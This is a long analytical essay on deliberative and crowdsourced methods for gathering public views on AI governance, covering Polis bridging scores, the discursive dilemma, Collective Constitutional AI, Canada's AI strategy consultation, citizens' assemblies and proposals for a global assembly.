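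Suppose 1,000 people split into two groups, 900 who are worried about AI and 100 who are enthusiastic about it. Everyone votes on whether work on the most powerful AI systems should halt (statement A) and whether companies should publish their safety tests (statement B).

| Statement | Agreement in group of 900 | Agreement in group of 100 | Total agreement | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
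| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.19 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.45 |

The cross-group score for A is (811/902) × (21/102), or 0.19, and the score for B is (631/902) × (66/102), or 0.45. B scores more than twice as high, even though A has 135 more supporters.

Most people on both sides find B acceptable, so a government acting on it would face less organised opposition. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Even a single small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it.

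The scoring mainly disadvantages the large group, whose favourite proposal scores too low to be noticed although 810 of its 900 members support it. Groups count equally whatever their size, so individual votes carry very unequal weight. One more supporter from the small group raises statement B's score almost ten times as much as one more from the large group, and statement A's score almost 40 times as much. A hundred people who agreed in advance to vote the same way might be able to form their own group and block proposals they disliked.

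Some minorities get no such protection. If 50 people who have lost their jobs to automation are scattered through the group of 900, they make up less than 6% of it, and their objections barely affect the score. The score protects a minority only if its members' votes across all the statements place them in a group of their own, which has little to do with how much they stand to lose.

A false statement can score highly if both groups believe it. A high score can also rest on very few votes. A new statement with three votes from each group, all in favour, scores (4/5)², or 0.64, and outranks B, which has 1,000 votes.

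### How much depends on the groups

The score is only as meaningful as the groups behind it. Polis always reports at least two groups, even when participants broadly agree. It also starts each calculation from the previous result, which keeps the map more stable during a conversation but makes the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but a Polis result showing two groups is weaker evidence of a divided public than it seems.

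Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare the Polis score with the one used by Remesh, a similar platform. Remesh usually works with groups that the organisers define beforehand, such as age groups or political parties, and ranks a statement by its lowest approval in any of them. Both rules would rank B above A, but they don't always agree. Suppose a population splits into groups of 70% and 30%, and two statements each have 60% support overall. One has 60% support in both groups, and the other has 43% in the larger group and 100% in the smaller. Remesh ranks the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43. The Polis product ranks the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it.

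Blair and colleagues tested the Polis method on data from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who marked every candidate they approved of. The method ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval and supporters across the spectrum, 11th of 12. They propose a measure that considers many ways of dividing people instead of relying on one set of groups. For each statement, it divides people into supporters and opponents of another statement, measures the first statement's approval on both sides, and averages the result over all such divisions. This measure ranked Bayrou first.

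The researchers also deleted some of the votes to test whether the rankings would hold. Their own measures stayed fairly stable, but the Polis ranking became unreliable once fewer than half of the votes remained. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, its ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the true one. A typical Polis data set contains only about 15% of the possible votes. The test was harsher than real use, though, because it had only 12 candidates. At 15%, each person would cast about two votes, compared with about 19 in a typical conversation of 128 statements.

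When Polis chooses those statements, it favours ones that are new, that help to place people on the map or that may build consensus, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis*. Gelauff calculated that, after ten votes, the preference for consensus gives a unanimously supported statement 121 times as much weight in the draw as an equally distinctive one that everyone disagrees with. An unpopular warning could therefore disappear from view before many people had considered it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance, so conversations held at different times followed different rules.

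The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says a conversation could split evenly on every statement, but "it never seems to". In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Uneven exposure probably explains little of this, since the figure is still 80% when statements with a single vote are included. People may simply write statements that others find easy to accept. Much of the common ground found on these platforms could therefore consist of general principles, leaving the disagreements to whoever has to apply them.

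### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting on separate statements creates another problem, which no amount of data can solve. Suppose three people consider two premises about AI risk and the conclusion that combines them:

| Person | By 2050, AI will outperform people at most work | AI that capable would escape human control | By 2050, AI will outperform people at most work and escape their control |
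|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three people are consistent, yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The gap between support for the premises and support for the conclusion can grow with more premises. If five people each reject a different one of five premises, every premise has 80% support and nobody accepts the conclusion.

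Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If each "yes" to a premise becomes 90% and each "no" becomes 10%, the average for each premise is 63%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 40% chance of losing control. But the three people's own estimates of the conclusion are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. An organiser could report either figure as the group's view.

Voting on the premises may be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose both premises are true, and each person has a 70% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of everyone else and of their other answer. In a crowd of thousands, about 70% will accept each premise, so both will pass. But only about 49% will accept both, so a vote on the conclusion will probably fail even though the conclusion is true. This argument depends on the errors being independent. If most people share a mistaken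 belief about whether engineers can control advanced AI, a vote on the premises will also give the wrong answer.

If the aim is to decide what to do, people may reasonably object to a policy based on a conclusion that most of them reject. Whatever the aim, organisers should choose how to combine the votes before seeing them. Otherwise, they could pick the method that gives the answer they prefer.

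Discussion can help here where separate votes can't. Persons 2 and 3 both reject the conclusion, but each does so by denying a premise that the other accepts. In a small group they would probably discover this, and one of them might change their mind. On a statement-voting platform, their votes would show that they agree on the conclusion and disagree on the premises, but neither could ask the other why.

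### The 2023 ranking of AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project used a simpler rule in its 2023 exercise with 1,000 Americans, ranking statements by their wins and losses in paired votes without looking for opinion groups. The top statement scored 67, which reflects how often people chose it over other statements, not the percentage who agreed with it.

The organisers sorted the 136 statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Misuse was the highest-ranked type of risk, while advanced AI, which included AI "taking over", came sixth overall. The lowest-ranked statement was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let the technology run wild.

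The organisers conclude from this that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be true, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. A call for "sufficient regulations" covers every danger, so it has an advantage over a statement about a single one. The organisers also wrote two-thirds of the statements, and a category's average depends on how they worded them. Participants wrote all of the top five statements.

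Participants received no balanced briefing and did not take a second survey. They could respond to other people's statements only by voting, except for six who later joined a round table with OpenAI. One of the six said she was growing dependent on ChatGPT and compared this to GPS weakening people's sense of direction. Such exchanges reveal reasons that a ranking omits, but six volunteers can't show how the other 994 participants would have responded to those reasons.

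### Writing rules for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the cross-group score to write rules for a language model. Anthropic normally trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles by which the model judges its own answers. The researchers asked 1,002 Americans to help write a public version using a modified form of Polis. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything the training method couldn't put into practice, which left 275 statements.

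Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, including disability.

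The public constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. But participants never voted on it as a whole, so most people could accept each idea while few accepted all of them, a version of the discursive dilemma. If 95% of people accepted each of the 95 ideas, and their objections were unrelated, fewer than 1% would accept them all. The principles can also conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unkind. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle such conflicts, and write that these choices need much more human input.

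The exercise did not inform people about AI before they voted. In pilots, the researchers had trouble with participants who knew nothing about the subject, even after trying to educate them, so they screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. A deliberative poll would have tried to brief these people. Excluding them made the statements more usable, but it left the least informed part of the population out of the "public" constitution. Participants voted but did not exchange arguments, and the researchers did not survey them again afterwards.

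### Collective dialogues

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, came closer to deliberation. They developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set took about two weeks and involved more than 1,500 Americans.

In the first stage, 200 to 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software predicted how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't read. The researchers picked answers that did well across age, gender, religion, race, education and party, and GPT-4 turned these into 30 to 40 draft clauses, from which the organisers selected between 7 and 15. Experts then revised the text. For instance, doctors asked for guidance on which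 medical sources to trust most, which led to a clause ranking professional societies' guidelines above individual studies. After another round of public comments, about 1,000 new participants saw arguments for and against the revised guidelines, then voted on the guidelines.

Overall support ranged from 75% for the medical guidelines to 81% for those on conflicts, and each of the three sets had at least 70% support in every demographic group. Because people voted on each set as a whole as well as clause by clause, the result avoids the main weakness of the public constitution. The public's influence on the text is less clear, because two-thirds of the participants saw only the finished version, and organisers, experts and GPT-4 had all made choices during the process.

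Konya and colleagues also looked for changes of opinion. They asked some participants before and after the early dialogues whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions, and the share saying yes rose each time. In the final stage, support for the guidelines rose after people had evaluated the individual clauses. The researchers call this basic evidence of deliberation, but they report no control group, and people who have just approved a series of clauses may want to be consistent when asked about the guidelines as a whole. Greater confidence in the public's insight is also different from a change of view about AI risk.

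### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since started a recurring international exercise. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* says it collects responses from thousands of people in over 70 countries and publishes the data for anyone to use. According to *Global Dialogues*, participants respond to scenarios and to questions that AI companies, governments and other partners can submit. The main output is a growing record of people's views, values and experiences of AI, which the organisers want to use to inform decisions and build tests for AI systems.

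Repeated rounds can reveal trends, but without a control group they can't show the effect of information or discussion. If each round recruits different people, some of the change will also come from differences in who answered.

### Canada's 64,600 written answers

Governments more often ask for written comments, which are harder to combine than votes. In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, held a 30-day consultation on the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent over 64,600 answers to 26 open questions. Anyone could respond, so the respondents were not a representative sample.

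According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, aiming to have at least 90% of the answers in the right category. The ministry then drafted its report partly from the models' summaries and copied some passages directly.

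A 90% success rate allows for about 6,460 misplaced answers. The main themes would survive random errors, but the rarest concerns would disappear if the models tended to misclassify unusual arguments under common themes. The ministry says it consulted outside experts on how to find meaningful minority opinions, but its summary doesn't give the number of supporters for any theme. When it reports that "many" people warned of an AI bubble, readers can't tell whether that means 500 people or 5,000.

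BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports the technology news site's own count of the responses, which found a divided public. To its credit, the ministry had published the responses, which made an independent count possible. A spokesperson for the minister did not comment on how the government had weighted them. The summary says that people were split between optimism and scepticism, but its conclusion refers to "general consensus" on what public trust requires. Both could be true, because people can agree that AI companies should be transparent while disagreeing about whether the country should adopt AI quickly. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised the ministry's heavy reliance on AI, and BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argues that the method would not fare well in scientific peer review.

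The questions had already narrowed the result. Fourteen of the 26 were about research, adoption, commercialisation and helping Canadian companies grow, and none asked whether Canada should slow AI down. The timetable also affected who took part. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Only 4% of the 3,146 respondents who answered the question about age were under 25.

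### Why these exercises can't show the effect of deliberation

Four of these exercises can be compared on the basic elements of a deliberative poll:

| Exercise | Information beforehand | Exchange between participants | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of AI risks | No balanced briefing | Votes on others' statements; round table for six | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Instructions only | Votes on others' statements | No |
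| Collective dialogues | Briefing on the issue; arguments for and against in the final stage | Votes on others' written answers | A few questions, without a control group |
| Canadian consultation | No balanced briefing | None | No |

Most of these exercises asked for each opinion only once, so their data can't show whether the results differ from what the same people would have said in an ordinary poll.

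Voting on other people's statements might itself change minds. Someone who had never thought about dependence on AI might begin to worry after reading a statement about it. But the platforms usually record only one vote per statement, so a change of mind halfway through goes unrecorded. Earlier votes also partly determine the order in which people see statements, which makes it hard to compare early voters with late ones.

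### The case for speed, reach and repetition

Defenders of these methods can reply that they are meant to provide public input quickly and at low cost. Konya and colleagues say a citizens' assembly can take months to organise and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Their process cost around $10,000 per run, or less than $7 per participant, so $500,000 would pay for 50 runs, each on a different question. When companies release new AI systems every few months, an answer within two weeks may be more useful than a better-considered one that arrives after the decision.

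The platforms can also reach people whom an assembly would miss. Participants can vote from a phone for four minutes without giving up a weekend, and organisers can collect views in dozens of countries at once. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants. Open statements let ordinary people raise concerns that the organisers overlooked, as the top five places in the AI risk ranking suggest. Regular rounds could detect a shift in opinion after an accident or a new product.

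These are good arguments for using the platforms to find out what people think, especially about values. They are weaker arguments for using the platforms to answer questions of fact, because adding voters and rounds doesn't remove biases that voters share.

Some organisers combine the two approaches. During Austria's national climate assembly in 2022, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations, whose results fed into the assembly's six weekends of meetings. The public helped to set the agenda, which a small group then had time to examine. An assembly on AI risk could do the same, provided its members considered both the highest-scoring statements and those that one group strongly supported and another rejected.

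The platforms' low cost would also make it easy to test how information affects votes. Organisers could show half the participants a balanced briefing before they vote and the other half afterwards. With 1,000 participants, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points on a given statement.

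## Effects on non-participants and on decisions

A deliberation directly affects only the people who take part. It matters more widely only if it changes what other people think, or what governments and companies do. Lafont objects that the participants' considered view does not bind those who never deliberated. Suppose 45% of the public supports a pause in AI development, while support in a citizens' assembly starts at 45% and rises to 65%. A government that imposed the pause could tell opponents only that more of them would have agreed if they had taken part.

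Lafont therefore wants deliberation to reach the whole public. Her model is the United States Supreme Court, to which ordinary citizens can bring their grievances. Landemore shares the aim but finds the model surprisingly elitist, because a few appointed judges do the deliberating.

Landemore also gives some weight to Fishkin's reply that a good random sample shows what everyone would think under the same conditions. She cites two cases, neither about AI. In Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, two-thirds of voters supported decriminalisation, about the same share as in an earlier citizens' assembly. In France, the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals over nine months. Pollsters asked the public about 14 of the main ones, and a majority backed all but one, though by smaller margins than in the convention.

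An assembly can therefore reach conclusions close to public opinion. But the two cases don't show that an assembly persuaded the public, since many people may have held those views already. Examples of agreement also can't answer Lafont's objection, because it concerns cases where an assembly and the public disagree.

### What went wrong in the Great National Debate

France's Great National Debate of 2019 is Landemore's main example of the difficulties of large-scale deliberation. Besides its local meetings, lottery-selected assemblies and website, it gathered 18,847 books of grievances, nearly 17,000 letters and emails, and 5,400 contributions from stands in places such as post offices and railway stations. Five companies analysed the material and could map its themes, but nobody had a sound way to combine the comments of self-selected website users with the conclusions of randomly selected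 assemblies.

The parts of the debate also had little contact with one another. On the first evening of the regional assemblies, the organisers gave an hour-long slide presentation of the results so far, and it is unclear whether this influenced the participants. Many local meetings had self-appointed chairs. Landemore observed that the usual inequalities of age, gender and race determined who spoke. The public body first assigned to organise the debate had proposed a more orderly sequence, but it lost the job for what Landemore calls political reasons.

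The debate still affected people who did not attend. Its critics ran a rival "True Debate" with about 45,000 participants, and other people read about the debate and argued over it at home and at work. Twelve of 18 regional assemblies agreed that France needed a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. According to an organiser who presented the results to President Macron, this apparently convinced him to launch the climate convention. The clearest influence on a decision therefore came from about 1,400 people drawn by lot, rather than from the half a million who went to local meetings.

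The sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues that even the same group of people would reach different conclusions if a different person spoke first. If she is right, an assembly's result is partly an accident and a poor guide to what the public would think. The agreement between the assemblies suggests that chance doesn't decide everything, since 12 of the 18 conclusions were similar. However, all the assemblies worked from the same national agenda, so they may have agreed partly because the government had asked them the same questions.

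### One large room or many small ones

One of two ways Landemore considers of involving far more people is Velikanov's Mass Online Deliberation, in which participants share a single virtual room. Randomly chosen participants would evaluate the proposals. A Finnish consultation on off-road traffic law has tried this step, but Landemore knows of no trial of the whole design. She doubts that the exchange would stay deliberative and worries that people with minority views might stay quiet as a consensus forms around them. Participants would also be self-selected, as most were in the French debate.

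She finds it more promising to hold many assemblies drawn by lot and to reshuffle their members into new assemblies after each round. In principle, France's 67 million people could fill 670,000 assemblies of 100. They still couldn't all talk to one another, because a person who met 99 new people every weekend would need about 13,000 years to meet everyone.

People can hear most of the arguments without meeting everyone. If 1% of the population would raise a particular point, a group of ten has a 10% chance of including someone who would raise it. Someone who joins ten different groups, meeting 90 other people, has a 60% chance of hearing the point, and after 30 groups the chance is 93%. Landemore suggests stopping once further rounds add few new ideas, which software could detect by tracking how often people repeat earlier arguments.

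Software could also carry promising ideas from one assembly to another. This would spread good arguments, but it could spread plausible mistakes just as quickly, and the assemblies' errors would no longer be independent. Landemore accepts that it may be better to keep assemblies separate up to a point. The Buenos Aires experiment, where averaging worked best across separate groups, supports this.

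### A weekend for 1% of adults

The table is based on a hypothetical country with 50 million adults, roughly as many as France, that wants to give some of them a weekend of deliberation in groups of ten. The last column assumes that 2.2% of those invited take part, as in the Finnish citizens' parliament.

| Share of adults | Participants | Groups of ten | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 22 million |
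| 10% | 5 million | 500,000 | 224 million |
| 15% | 7.5 million | 750,000 | 335 million |

Involving 1%, or 500,000 people, would be demanding but possible, since about as many attended the French local meetings. With a human moderator in every group, the organisers would need 50,000 moderators for a single weekend, or 1,000 if they spread the event over 50 weekends. Paying each participant €100 would cost €50 million. If each group asked two questions, the experts would receive 100,000 questions per session.

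Landemore thinks 10% to 15% of the population might be enough for mass deliberation to count as legitimate, although she calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. If invitees took part at the Finnish rate, organisers would have to invite several times more adults than the country has to reach that share. Her proposal therefore depends on compulsory attendance or strong incentives.

If 1% of the population took part, the deliberation would barely change national opinion by itself. A rise of 20 percentage points in participants' support for a policy would raise national support by only 0.2 points. A larger effect would have to come from people who did not take part.

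### Reading what a mini-public concluded

The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review is the best-known attempt to inform people who did not take part in a deliberation. About two dozen voters, selected to resemble the state's electorate, spend several days studying an upcoming ballot measure. They question both campaigns and write a one-page statement of key facts and arguments, which appears in the official pamphlet mailed to voters.

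In *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Kristinn Már and John Gastil used survey experiments to test the effect of reading such a statement. Readers judged factual claims about the ballot measures more accurately than non-readers did, even when the facts did not favour their political side. This evidence is valuable because it concerns accuracy rather than agreement. It suggests that the work of a few people can correct false beliefs among voters who never met them.

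However, the researchers put the statement in front of people. In a real election, voters have to notice it and read it, so

average gain among all voters = share who read it × gain per reader

If reading the statement raised the share of questions answered correctly by 10 percentage points, and 40% of voters read it, the average gain across all voters would be 4 points. A report on AI risk does not normally accompany a ballot, and if only 2% of the public read it, the same benefit per reader would produce an average gain of 0.2 points. The Oregon statements also dealt with a single yes-or-no decision and with claims that people could check, so they are a better model for a vote on facial recognition than for a forecast of human extinction.

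The wider research is less conclusive. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of mini-publics' effects on non-participants and lasting effects on participants. They considered the evidence for most of these effects tentative because there was so little of it. The Oregon result is therefore a good reason to test similar statements about AI, but it can't reliably predict how large their effect would be.

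*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also cautions that people often keep relying on false information after seeing it corrected, and that hearing about other people's deliberation may have little effect on highly polarised issues. Some researchers have found that corrections backfire, though later work had difficulty reproducing this.

### Deliberation as preparation for voting

Fishkin and his colleagues therefore prefer to bring the public into the discussion. They cite the 2021 climate deliberation, whose participants linked climate more closely to their voting preferences a year later than the control group did. The researchers attribute this to lasting engagement with the subject, which they tested for using mediation analysis.

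The method divides the effect of deliberation into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through something else, such as worry about the climate:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is the effect of deliberation on worry, and b is the effect of worry on the outcome. For example, if deliberation raises worry by 0.5 points, and each point of worry adds 0.4 points to the importance of climate in a person's vote, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

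The researchers tested three such routes (worry, factual beliefs and knowledge), each over two periods. They found an indirect effect on how important people said climate was to their vote in five of the six tests. They found an indirect effect on which party people wanted to control Congress in only three. The evidence is therefore better for a lasting change in priorities than for a change in votes.

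Even the stronger result rests on the assumption that nothing else influenced both worry and voting, since worry was not randomly assigned. Someone who moved to the left during the year for other reasons might have become more worried about the climate and more supportive of a Democratic Congress, which would look like an indirect effect of worry.

Fishkin and his colleagues propose that mini-publics help set the agenda and that automated deliberation then prepare the wider public to vote. They hope this would reduce partisan division, clarify what people want and give policy more influence over elections. Other deliberative theorists would replace elected legislatures with assemblies drawn by lot, while "realist" critics consider the thoughtful voter a myth. Automated deliberation is a middle course between these positions, and cheap moderation makes mass deliberation more practical than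 it was when Fishkin and Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day.

It is less clear whether the benefits would hold at a much larger scale. Participants in the climate event belonged to a national sample of fewer than 1,000, so they had some reason to think their views would count. Each person in a deliberation of 50 million would have almost no influence on the result, and might reasonably not read the briefing. This is the problem of "rational ignorance" that the proposal is meant to solve. The study also measured only people who deliberated, so it can't show whether they influenced their friends or families.

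### What AI companies did with the results

Sponsors can publish a forum's results and say that the findings "informed" their work without changing anything. Good evidence of influence would show that a particular decision would have been different without the forum.

Anthropic has come closest. In 2023, it trained an experimental model on rules from an exercise with about 1,000 Americans. According to its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, it also made a small change to the constitution of its commercial models, adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, criticises it because a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public.

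Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. The interviews took a week in 2025, which shows how quickly a company can reach so many people. But this was a survey of users, not a deliberation, and it excluded people who avoid Claude.

OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. She describes Meta's forums on generative AI as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and names no product decision that Meta changed because of them.

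A match between a company's products and a forum's conclusions would not prove that the forum influenced the company. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents wanted users to approve the final step of risky tasks. If a company's agent now asks for approval before making a payment, the company may have already planned this to avoid complaints.

Companies could easily provide much better evidence. Before a forum, a company could deposit its draft policy with an outside organisation. Afterwards, it could publish the draft beside the final version and explain why it accepted or rejected each of the public's conclusions. Readers could then see what had changed, although a company that wanted to look responsive might deposit a deliberately poor draft.

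### Snohomish County

Local assemblies have an advantage in influencing decisions because a county government can act directly on advice about its own use of AI. In Snohomish County, participants strongly supported 35 recommendations after more than 1,000 hours of collective work, by New America's count. New America reports 40 participants, but *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) describes a group of 29. If 40 people started and 29 finished, more than a quarter dropped out, and the recommendations might reflect the views of those with the most time or interest.

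The county council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Recognition gives the recommendations a public hearing but does not amount to adopting them. Two county representatives were due to discuss the assembly at a New America event in November, which suggests continuing interest.

The council did take one important decision about AI that summer. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) describes a pause in data-centre development of at least six months, while the council works out permanent rules. The assembly had considered the environmental footprint of data centres, but the pause is weak evidence that it influenced the council. The council approved the pause in June, before it recognised the assembly's work, and councils have many other reasons to worry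 about data centres. A permanent rule that follows one of the assembly's recommendations and cites it would be better evidence.

### French-speaking Switzerland

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers of the Swiss assembly wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, volunteered to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of the volunteers in a weighted lottery, which corrected part of the educational bias among them. People with a university-level education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 38% of the final group.

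Over two weekends in November 2025, the members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. An exit survey of 39 members found that their view of AI had become more favourable on average. The survey had no control group, but the shift fits the pattern in most of the deliberative polls on everyday uses of AI.

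The organisers have promised to publicise the proposals and explore how they could contribute to future debates. EPFL AI Center does not report that any Swiss authority has decided to adopt any of them. Switzerland holds national votes several times a year, so a future vote on AI would be a good opportunity to try the Oregon approach of sending voters an assembly's one-page statement.

The assembly also illustrates why it is hard to separate public opinion from the host's influence. EPFL hosted the event, and its AI Center helped fund it. Marcel Salathé of the AI Center helped organise the event, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. One of the proposals is to provide lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named among the possible recipients.

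That doesn't show that anyone steered the result. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so support for public research may have been there from the start. The members also gave the organisers high marks for neutrality, but people can judge only whether the speakers seemed fair, and may not notice a missing argument. Repeating the assembly with a different host and different experts would be a stronger test than these ratings.

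### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Campaigners want public deliberation to inform international negotiations too. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five possible designs. One would use regional panels to give public input on scientific reports or global summits. Another would combine a global assembly drawn by lot with assemblies that communities organise themselves, to get both a representative core and wide participation.

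Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which Connected by Data acts as interim secretariat, wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. It launched a white paper alongside a series of events in Geneva in July 2026. At the end of that month it published recommendations on how the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance could support a citizens' track, and by September it was working on a toolkit for community assemblies. The recommendations are requests to the UN. A documented change would be a formal place on the agenda for citizens' conclusions and a duty on governments to respond to them.

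Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a permanent global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. They hope it could educate and involve millions of people, and bring public voices into the debate about AI development, which governments treat as a race.

### Should a global assembly set the pace of AI?

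In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development of frontier AI. Later that month, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears its competitors, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will do the same. The table gives one country's payoffs in a simple version, with illustrative numbers.

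| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds. Each side needs enough confidence that the other will slow down, but neither needs a world government to force it to.

Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The companies have promised outside evaluators close access to their systems. But evaluators whom the companies engage and who use the companies' definitions of risk will not reassure a rival government. A citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments might reassure it.

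The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a country would do better to race whatever its rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance could not solve. Landemore and Tang value a lead less than a shared slowdown because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely may prefer the lead, so the disagreement about AI risk still matters. An assembly could help such a government trust its rival, but would first have to convince the government of the danger.

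Finding members whom both governments trusted would also be difficult. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. The US government might not accept advice from an assembly with that makeup, and the Chinese government might object to Chinese members speaking freely. The members also could not inspect an AI system themselves, so they would rely on technical evaluators, whose selection would be as contentious as before.

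A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a faster plan in three stages. First, AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people and, within months, draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. Online groups would then discuss the draft, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes governments and campaigners will come to invoke it as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

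The first stage would use the AI companies' own platforms, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. It would therefore lack the independence that Landemore and Tang ask for in September. Landemore acknowledges the risk, citing an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values in the answers of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, and that the answers tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than exists worldwide. She suggests using several models and breaking the results down by region, though the companies would still control all the models.

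### The case for smaller assemblies

Critics of a global assembly can point out that a clear public view does not necessarily lead to action. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. If that support has not been enough to produce action, a global assembly that reached the same conclusion would add reasons and a fairer process, but no power to enforce it. Austin argues that AI governance has to be accountable as well as representative and transparent. An advisory assembly can't provide accountability unless someone is required to respond to it.

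Residents can hold a county council to account for its response to a local assembly by asking what it did about a particular recommendation and voting against its members if the reply is poor. But a county controls little of what makes AI dangerous. It can decide whether its staff use a chatbot or whether a company builds a data centre on its land, but not how fast OpenAI or a Chinese competitor develops its next model. Only national governments and the companies can decide that. National assemblies are therefore a reasonable compromise, because they could draw on local ones and still address those with the power to act.

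Xiyue suggests two tasks that would suit assemblies at this level. An assembly could set limits before an emergency within which officials may act quickly, then review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Both tasks involve judgements about acceptable conduct, and the review would give the assembly a continuing role after initial media coverage had declined.

Other critics doubt that an assembly is the right place to start. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unlike an assembly, which disbands after its final weekend, a trade union or a campaign can press its case again when a government ignores it. Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative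 Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warn that online participation can attract much activity without giving people real influence, unless institutions commit to using it.

A different concern, among people who worry about catastrophic risk, is that a global assembly might come too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a distant problem. Governments might have cited its conclusion for decades. The post also predicts that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries.

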